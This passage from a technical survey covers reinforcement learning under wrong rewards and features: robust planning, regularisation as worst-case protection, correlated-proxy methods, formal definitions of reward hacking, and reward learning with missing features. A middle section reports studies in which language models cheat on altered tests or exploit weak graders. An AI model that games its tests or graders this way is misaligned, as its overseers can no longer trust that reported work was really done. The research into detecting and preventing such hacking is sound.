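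Halving the second part of the error takes four times as many comparisons of short pieces in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. Assuming perfect performance is easier for people, but it biases the learned reward until the lower level performs well.

All these guarantees assume that the agent can reach every goal it might choose, and they compare the agent only with the best policy that uses those goals. If the goals are badly chosen, an agent may satisfy the theorem and still produce a poor essay. Yan and Lipton show how an agent given several candidate sets of goals can try them out and learn to do nearly as well as it would with the best set. Someone who knows how to divide up the task still has to supply the candidates.

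## Planning for the worst case: uncertain dynamics and uncertain rewards

A designer who cannot correct a faulty model or reward may still know roughly how large the error could be. The agent can then look for the policy with the best worst-case performance within those limits. Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed the standard theory in two papers from 2005. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973.

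### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process has a whole set of possible transition probabilities, the uncertainty set, in place of a single model. If J(π, P) is the return of policy π under transition probabilities P, the agent looks for

max over π of [ min over P in the uncertainty set of J(π, P) ]

It is as if an adversary saw the agent's policy and then picked the worst model for it. In the simplest case, the Bellman equation needs only one extra minimum, taken over the probabilities p that the set allows for that state and action:

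V(s) = maxₐ minₚ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Suppose the planner in the corridor world does not know whether "up" leads from B straight to D or has no effect there. D is worth 9, and going right from B is worth 7. Going up from B is worth −1 + 9 = 8 if the shortcut exists but only −1 + 7 = 6 if it doesn't. The robust planner uses the lower value, 6, for going up, so it goes right. Its return from the start is 6 whether or not the shortcut exists, which is 1 less than it could have got if the shortcut does exist. Wrongly trusting the shortcut, as in the earlier example, gives −100.

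### Rectangular sets

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action, which is correct only if the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for others. Researchers call the adversary's set of options rectangular when this condition holds, because a rectangle contains every combination of an allowed width and an allowed height. A weaker version of the condition still requires independent choices for each state, but lets the choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other.

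Rectangular sets keep the problem solvable because, for a fixed agent policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The usual methods therefore work, and each update still shrinks the error by a factor of γ.

For general uncertainty sets, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard. In Grand-Clément's proof, the agent moves around a network and receives a reward only at its starting point, and the adversary picks the routes to delay each return. A joint constraint requires the probabilities of entering each point to add up to 1, as the probabilities of leaving it do. This limits the average time between returns to the number of points, and the adversary can reach that limit only with a tour that visits every point once. Computing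 the worst case would therefore solve the well-known hard problem of deciding whether such a tour exists. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, rectangular sets are the only ones that a Bellman-type equation can handle.

A drawback of rectangular sets is that they may include combinations the designer knows to be impossible. Suppose exactly one of the corridor's four cells is slippery, so that the right move there works only half the time. Wherever that cell is, the agent needs five steps on average and its return is 5. But a rectangular set has to allow each cell to be slippery regardless of the others. In its worst case all four are slippery, the journey takes eight steps on average, and the return is 2. Ou and Bi (2024) note in their review of the field, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, that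 rectangular assumptions have a reputation for being too conservative.

### Robust options

In their 2018 paper, Mankowitz and colleagues combined worst-case planning with options. Their algorithm, robust options policy iteration (ROPI), starts from a nominal model, which is the designer's best guess, and an uncertainty set. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current options in the nominal model and record what happens.
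2. Estimate the values from features, using the worst next-state value in the set for each update.
3. Adjust the options and the rule for choosing between them by a policy gradient based on those worst-case values.

The gradient provably converges to zero, but the policy may again be a poor local optimum. The proof also assumes that the value estimates can express the optimal value function, so it covers poor features in the policy but not in the value estimates.

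The first test used CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step, up to 200. The agent trained with a pole of 0.5 metres and then had to balance poles of up to 5 metres. A flat policy that pushed left or right with the same probabilities in every state failed at every length. ASAP, the method that learns options together with their regions, then learned two options, each with its own fixed probabilities. The researchers expected these options to work only for poles of about 0.5 metres, but the options worked for all the lengths. A robust version of ASAP also succeeded, but ordinary ASAP had left no failures for it to correct.

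Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this robustness to the coarse regions. One option always pushed right and the other always left, and the boundary between them split the range of pole angles and speeds roughly in half. A pole of a different length moves to a slightly different state, but usually in the same region, where the same push is still correct. The test may also have been easy, since 0.5 metres was the shortest length and longer poles fall more slowly. In either case, the robustness came from the simple rule, which a flat policy with the region as an input could also have followed.

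The second test used the deep network described earlier, which learned both CartPole and Acrobot (the two-link arm) once each task had its own last layer, treated as an option. But its performance fell when the pole's length or the arm's mass changed, especially in CartPole. When trained with worst-case updates, the same network solved both tasks for poles of 0.5 to 5 metres and arm masses of 1 to 5.5 kilograms.

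Options thus dealt with the feature problem, and robust training dealt with the dynamics error. However, the comparison gave robust training an advantage. Its uncertainty set of five pole lengths between 0.5 and 5 metres and five masses between 1 and 5 kilograms covered nearly the same range as the test, while the ordinary network had trained on only one length and one mass. Training the ordinary network on a random mixture of lengths and masses would have shown whether it needed worst-case training or just more variety.

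### A range for the bonus in D

Worst-case planning also works for rewards, with a set of possible rewards in place of a set of models. In the corridor with the faulty bonus for steps that end in D, the intended bonus is 0, but the planner is given only a range of possible values.

| Range for the bonus | Worst case for going straight to G | Worst case for staying in D | Planner's choice | Intended return |
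|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 6 | −100 | go to G | 6 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 7 | −2 | go to G | 6 |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 7.2 | 17.6 | stay in D | −100 |

Lowering the bonus never raises any policy's return, so the worst case is always the lowest bonus in the range. The robust planner therefore acts like an ordinary planner that uses that bonus.

The range from 1 to 1.5 leads to the right choice even though it doesn't contain the true value, because a bonus of 1 only just cancels the penalty for waiting in D. The agent could wait there for a few steps before leaving without lowering its worst case, but a lower end just below 1 would rule this out. The worst-case return over this range is 7, which is no longer a guarantee because the intended return is 6. Robust planning protects the agent only if the range extends far enough towards the true value, and a range from 1.2 to 1.5 gives no protection.

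### Why worst-case rewards act like a penalty

Often every reward is uncertain, and the designer assumes a limit on the total error. Consider a single decision in which the agent takes action a with probability π(a) for a reward of r(a). The adversary can change each reward by u(a), as long as the squares of these changes add up to at most α². The sum of the terms π(a)u(a) is smallest when the changes are proportional to −π(a), so

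minᵤ Σₐ π(a) [ r(a) + u(a) ] = Σₐ π(a) r(a) − α √( Σₐ π(a)² )

The worst case is the ordinary average minus a penalty, called a regulariser, that depends only on the policy. The penalty is α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. That square root is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and about 0.71 if it tosses a coin between two. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0.8, and α = 0.5. Always taking the better one guarantees 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while tossing a coin guarantees about 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. The coin toss does better because the adversary can no longer concentrate its changes to the rewards on the one action the agent is sure to take.

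*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves the corresponding result for whole decision processes and shows that planning against uncertain rewards converges as fast as ordinary planning. A later version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), gives the penalty above for an adversary with a separate budget in each state.

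The penalty depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. If the adversary could lower every reward independently by up to e, every policy would lose e on each step in the worst case. In a discounted task that never ends, this would lower all returns by the same amount, so the planner would choose the same policy as it would without uncertainty. Robust planning changes behaviour only if the adversary can lower the returns of some policies more than others.

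### Policy entropy and state entropy

Entropy, a common regulariser, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A policy's entropy in state s is −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s). Eysenbach and Levine connected rewarding this entropy with planning against uncertain rewards in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They had proved in an earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), that entropy regularisation can solve any problem with a set of possible rewards, given the right starting reward. But the reward in their proof is the logarithm of the robust policy, so finding it still requires solving the robust problem.

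*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren et al., 2025) compares policy entropy with state entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the states. Regularizing with either is equivalent to planning against an adversary that changes the rewards. With policy entropy, the adversary responds to the action probabilities in each state and reduces rewards most for the actions the agent favours, while with state entropy it responds to where the agent spends its time.

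The entropy weight α controls how far the adversary can concentrate its changes. When α is close to zero, the adversary can lower each state's reward by only a fixed amount, and the regulariser vanishes. When α is very large, the limit applies only to the average reduction over all states, so the adversary can remove almost all of one state's reward.

In their experiments, agents learned to cross an empty grid and then faced changes they had not seen in training. Each regulariser had the highest strength that reduced performance in the original grid by less than 5%. State entropy helped most when a large wall blocked part of the grid or the goal moved. Both kinds of entropy helped with small scattered obstacles, policy entropy slightly more. An agent with policy entropy varies its steps around one main route, while state entropy encourages an agent to learn several routes. The state-entropy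 agents also used some policy entropy to keep training stable.

State entropy is harder to estimate because it requires many runs. If the agent estimates it from a single run, it may learn to take one long detour through as many states as possible, which gives it no alternative routes. In a task where a robot arm had to push a puck to a target, the advantage of state entropy became unclear when the agent used only four runs per estimate.

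Ashlag and colleagues also proved that no regulariser based only on the policy and the nominal model can reproduce the worst case over a set of dynamics. If every step gives the same reward in a task that never ends, the return doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the regulariser must be zero. Since the regulariser doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for every other reward too. However, state entropy gives a lower bound on the return under some changes in the dynamics. Neither kind of entropy reliably protects against bad luck in a known problem, and that protection is closer to the purpose of a threshold.

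A general preference for variety gives little protection against one large, specific reward error. In the corridor with a bonus of 1.5, staying in D, where the agent would spend 97 of its 100 steps, has a state entropy of 0.17. Going straight to G, with one step in each cell, has an entropy of 1.39. Entropy therefore favours going to G, but the specified return for staying is higher by 39.5, so α would have to exceed about 32 to reverse the order.

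### Rewards that correlate with the specified one

A designer who can't give a range for each reward may still know how closely the specified reward tracks the intended one in familiar situations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a reference policy, such as the one already in use, and assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation r over the steps this policy takes. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the specified reward leads to a lower intended return than the reference policy's.

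Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. If μ(s, a) is the share of time the new policy spends on a state and action, and μ₀(s, a) is the reference policy's share, the penalty is proportional to the square root of

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

A policy that spends much of its time on steps the reference policy rarely takes has a large χ² divergence from it. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalizing this divergence gives a lower bound on the improvement in intended return. In their tests, this penalty worked better than the usual one, which compares only action probabilities.

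Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan instead for the worst of all the rewards that have the given correlation. They derived a formula for that worst case. Let E be the average specified reward per step under the new policy, rescaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. On the same scale for the intended reward, the worst-case change from the reference policy is

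rE − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

The corridor shows why a high correlation gives little reassurance. Suppose the reference policy chooses each action by coin toss, and each finished episode is treated as staying in G with a reward of 0 per step until step 100. The specified reward, with its bonus of 1.5, has a correlation of about 0.97 with the intended one, mainly because both give 9 for the step into G.

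| Behaviour | Specified return | Worst case | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at every step | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Go straight to G | 7.5 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Stay in D until time runs out | 47 | −159 | −100 |

The formula keeps the planner well away from D. But it also ranks going straight below tossing a coin, and no other policy has a better worst case than the coin toss. The planner would therefore keep the reference policy and forgo the remaining 4. The set is so broad that it includes rewards for wasted moves, which no designer of this corridor would want.

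Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method, Max-Min, with ORPO in five environments known for reward hacking. The worst cases in the table use the rescaled measure and exclude steps that the reference policy never takes.

| Environment | Intended return: reference policy | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
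| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min had the better worst case in all five environments, as expected of a method that optimises it. On the intended reward, ORPO did better in three of the five. In the pandemic simulation, however, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, so it had hacked the reward, while Max-Min did better than the reference policy. ORPO also had an advantage because the researchers chose its settings by the intended return, which a designer usually cannot measure during training.

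The results depended heavily on r, which the designer has to guess. The researchers tried nine values in four of the environments, and only 13 of the 36 agents had a higher intended return than the reference policy. In traffic control, r = 0.3 gave −750, while r = 0.1 gave −1,428 and r = 0.9 gave −1,337. An agent could always have copied the reference policy, so some of these failures probably come from training or from errors in estimating χ². Choosing r by the worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the intended reward, produced an agent that beat the reference policy in all four environments.

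A second version of the method narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown, non-negative weights. This raised the intended return from −750 to −675 in traffic control and from −11.0 to −9.9 in the pandemic simulation. The extra knowledge has to be correct, though. When the intended reward used quantities that were missing in training, this version's worst case in the pandemic simulation fell from 0.65 to −0.17.

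### Leaving out rewards that make no difference

An uncertainty set can also be larger than necessary because many of its reward functions favour the same behaviour. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, remove reward functions that differ from another member only by potential-based shaping, which shifts every policy's return equally. In their example, two actions lead to the same next state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1. Shaping can only add the same amount to both rewards, so only their difference affects the choice, and the set can be reduced from two dimensions to one.

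They proved that every policy keeps the same worst-case return if the potential is zero where episodes start, so in theory the smaller set gives no extra protection. It helps in training because the adversary searches for bad rewards using noisy estimates and can otherwise waste steps on changes that make no difference. In a small grid world, removing those changes from the set clearly raised the worst-case return.

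For larger tasks, the researchers trained a network to subtract the shaping part of the reward and then used ordinary regularised training. They tested this on five simulated robots, two Atari games and a robot hand. Without any change to the reward, returns rose by 9% to 38% with policy entropy as the regulariser, and by 12% to 108% with a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

The gains under a wrong reward were harder to interpret. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the researchers shifted the training reward so that walking backwards could earn reward. Measured by the original reward, their method then scored −188 and the standard method −260. When they restored a quarter, half and three quarters of the shaping they had removed, their method's score fell to −197, −207 and −252. This decline supports their explanation, but both agents had failed at the task, since without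 the shifts they scored about 3,400 and 2,900.

Removing shaping would not repair the corridor, because the bonus in D is not potential-based.

### Inferring the set from the designer's reward

The methods so far take the uncertainty set, or its size, as given. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the possible rewards from the specified one. It treats the specified reward as evidence of what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in the context where the designer wrote the reward. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). It combines this assumption with a prior distribution over intended rewards, using Bayes' rule, to get a distribution over the rewards the designer may have meant.

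Suppose the designer wrote the bonus of 1.5 for an earlier corridor in which every action in D led to G. The agent could not wait in D, so a bonus of 0 and a bonus of 1.5 led to the same behaviour. The designer's choice of 1.5 is therefore no evidence of what waiting in D is worth. If the prior allows any bonus between 0 and 1.5, the whole range remains possible. A cautious planner in the present corridor then goes straight to G, as in the first row of the table of ranges.

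Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximate versions of this inference to plan cautiously in new environments, and report that it can help reduce side effects and reward hacking. The method is most useful when the designer's reward worked in training and fails only in a new situation. Its central assumption is wrong if the designer misjudged the training environment, as when a bonus already kept the agent in D during training.

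### The cost of caution

If the prior in the last example were much wider, the agent would become useless. Suppose the bonus could be anywhere between −200 and 1.5. The worst case for going straight to G is then 6 − 200 = −194, while standing still in A guarantees −100, so the robust planner never leaves A. Critics of worst-case planning object that it gives full weight to the worst possibility, however unlikely.

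The designer can estimate the uncertainty set from data. If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, then with at least 95% probability the robust policy does no worse than its worst-case return over the set; proving this is an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes. The designer can therefore leave out unlikely models at a known risk. For the correlation r, Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest collecting the intended reward for a sample of steps and computing a confidence interval.

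Another approach is to limit how much can go wrong at once. The notes also cover "lightning does not strike twice" uncertainty sets, which limit how many states can deviate from the expected model. A limit of one would suit the corridor with a single slippery cell. But these sets are not rectangular, so the simple Bellman equation no longer applies.

A planner can also minimise its largest regret, which is the gap between its return and the best return possible under the same reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng propose this for an unknown r. In the corridor with a bonus between −200 and 1.5, it changes the decision:

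| Behaviour | Regret if the bonus is −200 | Regret if the bonus is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still in A | 0 | 147 |
| Go straight to G | 94 | 39.5 |
| Stay in D until time runs out | 19,600 | 0 |

Going straight has the smallest maximum regret, 94, so the planner picks the right one of these three behaviours. Regret includes what the agent misses by standing still, which the worst-case return ignores. However, it also includes the specified return the agent misses by not staying in D, so a larger faulty bonus could still mislead the planner.

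The agent may also be able to learn which possibility is true. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two actions, where one always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After each attempt, it returns to the start. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and guarantees a return of 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, then repeat the action if it worked or switch if it didn't. This guarantees 4.29, compared with 4.74 for an agent that knew the answer from the start. Memory no longer helps if the adversary may also make both actions succeed half the time, because the result of the first attempt then doesn't help predict the next.

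## When features and rewards are both wrong

If the reward is wrong, an agent with poor features can do better than one with perfect features. Suppose the corridor has its faulty bonus of 1.5 for steps that end in D, and the agent has no features, so its policy is a single probability p of going right. An average of 1/(1 − p) steps then end in D, and the specified return is

10 − 2/p − 2/(1 − p) + 1.5/(1 − p) = 10 − 2/p − 0.5/(1 − p)

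This is highest at p = 2/3, whereas the intended return is highest at p = 1/2. The bonus more than offsets the wasted steps in D, so the agent goes right more often than it should. Its intended return is 10 − 3 − 6 = 1.

The table compares this agent with two others trained on the same faulty reward. Training is perfect in each case, so the feature gap and the reward gap add up to the whole drop from 6.

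| What the agent can distinguish | Best policy for the specified reward | Specified return | Intended return | Feature gap | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right with probability 2/3 | 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| {A, B} from {C, D}, with one option for each | Right, then up | 7.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Every cell | Go to D and stay | 47 | −100 | 0 | 106 |

The two options remove the feature gap without exposing the agent to the faulty bonus. The option for {C, D} cannot distinguish C from D, so if it sometimes goes right to stay in D, it is also delayed in C. On average, it spends as many extra steps in C, losing 1 per step, as in D, gaining 0.5 per step, so it does best by always going up.

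This protection depends on the partition. With the regions {A, B, C} and {D}, the best possible intended return is 3.17, higher than the 2 an agent without features can achieve. But the option for D now learns to stay there, and the intended return the agent actually gets is −100.

The order of repairs also matters. For the agent without features, removing the bonus and then adding features for every cell raises the intended return from 1 to 2 and then to 6. Adding the features first lowers the return from 1 to −100, and removing the bonus then raises it to 6.

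Better features can also make a wrong reward harmless. If the bonus is 0.9, waiting in D is no longer worthwhile. An agent that recognises every cell goes straight to G, so its reward gap is 0. The agent without features still goes right slightly too often, with a probability of about 0.57, and has a reward gap of 0.18.

### Which pairs of rewards are safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied how the danger of a wrong reward depends on the policies available. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

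J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. If the pair is unhackable, no change of policy within the set can raise one return while lowering the other. This is automatically true if one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order.

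Skalse and colleagues proved that no other pairs are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of visits. If two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently, some small change in the visits raises one return and lowers the other. When the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely in every state, some policy produces that change. The result also holds for the set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies does not make any other pair unhackable.

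A finite set of policies may leave out the ones on which two rewards would disagree. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set in which at least two policies differ in their visits, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some nontrivial reward that is not equivalent to it. The deterministic policies form such a set. But the reward a designer writes by mistake may not form an unhackable pair with the true one. For example, going straight to G and staying in D are both deterministic policies, and the faulty reward ranks them in the wrong order.

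Neither theorem settles the case of limited features. A policy that must act the same way in two cells cannot adjust its probabilities freely, so the impossibility result does not apply. If the policy can choose at random, the set of policies is infinite, so the result for finite sets does not apply either. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set of this kind that allows a non-trivial safe pair and another that does not, and they leave the general question open. Poor features may therefore make a wrong reward safe, but a designer cannot rely on it. The wrong reward is unsafe for the corridor agent without features, since raising p from 1/2 to 2/3 raises the specified return from 5 to 5.5 and lowers the intended return from 2 to 1.

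The agent with two options shows how strict the definition is. Suppose its option for {A, B} goes right half the time and its option for {C, D} always goes up. The specified return is 5.5 and the intended return is 4. If the first option instead always goes right and the second goes right three quarters of the time, the specified return rises to 6 and the intended return falls to 0. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, even though both rewards have the same best policy. If each option must be deterministic, only four policies remain, and both rewards rank them in the same order.

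Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. They conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. Fixed options limit the available policies, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* relies on a much smaller set. It proves that its repaired reward is unhackable when comparing only the reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward.

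### Do more capable agents exploit wrong rewards more?

Better features are one way to make an agent more capable. In 2022, Pan and colleagues also varied network size, training length and the precision of the agent's actions. In an Atari game where the reward put too little weight on flying smoothly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the specified return about the same but reduced the true return.

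Larger networks lowered the true reward in one of the four cases where the reward measured the right quantities but gave them the wrong weights, and in three of the four where it measured different quantities from the true reward. The exception in the second group was a version of the Atari game that rewarded staying alive without shooting. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points, which was the true aim.

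Pan and colleagues also tested whether programs could detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automated tests in programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. But within the Claude family, the newer and more capable models cheated less than an older one.

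*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) found the opposite trend on 30 large programming tasks that could be solved honestly. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates never disappeared, and it tended to grow with program size. But the gap is an imperfect measure of cheating, because a weak model may also fail the hidden tests after an honest attempt.

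These results are compatible if greater capability helps a model both to find exploits and to earn the reward honestly. In ImpossibleBench, honest solutions could not pass, so greater capability could only help a model find exploits. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. Two small language models returned to hacking when honest solutions earned too little reward. Limiting the number of correct solutions that counted in each training step made them return sooner. One of the models never returned to hacking when the tasks were easier.

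Larger models can still learn to exploit a bad reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. With this reward, the share of answers that a stronger model classed as hacking fell from 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% for one with 32 billion. Even so, 54.9% of the larger model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. In this experiment, improving the reward helped more than using a larger model. When the reward also compared answers with a reference answer, even the smallest model improved on average.

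Other studies also found that making a model larger does not by itself prevent reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with up to 32 billion parameters still exploited a weak grader, although the larger ones produced better work. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking appeared only above a threshold size, in models that showed some understanding of how to exploit the evaluator when probed. A remedy that works on small models may also fail on larger ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training models to give consistent answers reduced hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none on models with 70 billion, where hacking increased on average.

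The type of training may matter as much as capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, hacked its reward much more often.

### When the reward lacks a feature

Designers usually compute the reward from features too, and a feature missing from that computation causes a reward error even if the policy can distinguish every state. Suppose the sensor that triggers the bonus of 10 for reaching G cannot distinguish G from D. Going straight to G then has a specified return of −4 + 20 = 16, while staying in D has −100 + 980 = 880, so the agent stays in D even though it recognises every cell.

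Omitting something from the reward is sometimes harmless. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the reward omits the kitchen, it is still unhackable, though the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen. If the reward also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two clean. Omitting rooms is safe here as long as they are worth no more in total than any single room included.

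Omissions are more dangerous when improving one thing uses up resources that another needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but a shared limit prevents them all from increasing forever. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its reward includes.

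The damage can be unlimited. Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, whose sum cannot exceed 0, and the person's utility is

U = −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ

Each further unit of an attribute is then worth less than the one before. The robot starts at a = −2 and b = 2, where U is about −7.5, and its reward depends only on a. As it trades b for a, U rises to −2 at a = b = 0, the best possible value. The robot keeps trading, and U falls to about −55 at a = 4 and −22,000 at a = 10.

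Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens with any incomplete reward under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns on every attribute contribute most to satisfying the first condition.

They also analysed two remedies. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes exactly as they are, a suitable reward for the others measures real improvement. But the robot then has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The person can instead keep updating the reward so that it includes whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it takes. This guarantees improvement as long as the updates are frequent enough and the robot doesn't waste resources. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of b for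 a tiny gain in a, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in their model.

### Learning a reward when features are missing

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward from a teacher's behaviour. It usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and estimates the weights. If an important feature is missing, the program may match the teacher perfectly on the features it has and still earn little of the true reward.

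Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, illustrate this with a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner perceives only whether it is in the middle cell. The teacher moves to the right end and alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 per step. A learner that alternates between the first two cells matches everything it perceived in the demonstration, but it averages −0.75 per step. The teacher can reduce the possible loss by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner may still alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left, but it then loses only 0.25 per step.

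They measure the danger by a number called the teaching risk, ρ. Scale the true reward's weights so that their squares add up to 1. If the learner simply lacks some of the features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on those features. For a learner that matches the teacher perfectly on the features it has,

| J(teacher) − J(learner) | ≤ ρ · ‖μ_T − μ_L‖

where μ_T and μ_L list the discounted totals of every true feature under the two policies. In the row of cells, ρ is 1, the highest possible value, because the middle cell's weight is 0. Adding a feature for the right end reduces ρ to 0.77, and adding one for the left end as well reduces it to 0.45.

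Haug and colleagues used this to choose which features to teach, always adding the one that reduces ρ the most. In 100 random grid worlds, their algorithm did much better than adding features at random and nearly as well as a slower method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature. However, the teacher has to know the true weights and what the learner can perceive, and a person correcting a household robot usually cannot write down either.

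Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, designed a method for that situation. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes it aside. If the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, no choice of weights explains the push well. To detect this, the robot assumes that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the trajectory's total reward, and estimates β along with the weights. A low β suggests that a feature is missing, though a clumsy push would also lower it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) had tested this idea on human demonstrations and corrections.

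The robot then asks for "feature traces". The person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature has a high value, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. The feature should decrease along the way, so a trace of 39 positions gives 741 ordered pairs for training a small neural network. The robot adds the network's output to its list of features and uses the original push to set the new weight.

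Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks, each with one missing feature. The learned reward was closer to the true one than a reward that a network learned from full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data. In a simulator, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features that were far better than random and not significantly worse than those taught by experts. But the researchers told them which feature to teach, and people may find it harder to work out for themselves what is missing, or to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

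More recent methods use other kinds of human input. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), spoken or written corrections specify the features, and demonstrations determine their weights. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people express a preference by changing the objects around the robot, since one push can alter many features at once.

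A robot may also have the right feature but too little evidence about its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) detects such features and requests demonstrations that focus on them, while *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks people to compare options. The second method assumes the designer has already supplied the candidate features, so it would not discover the laptop problem. A learner with too many features may give weight to irrelevant ones. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer from a person's instruction which parts of the state matter, and trains the reward to ignore the rest.

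### Wrong assumptions about the person

Even a program that has every relevant feature can infer the wrong reward if its model of the person it observes is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, discuss mistakes about what people can do, what they know and what they are planning. For example, someone might walk to a café without knowing that it has closed. A program that assumes they knew would infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

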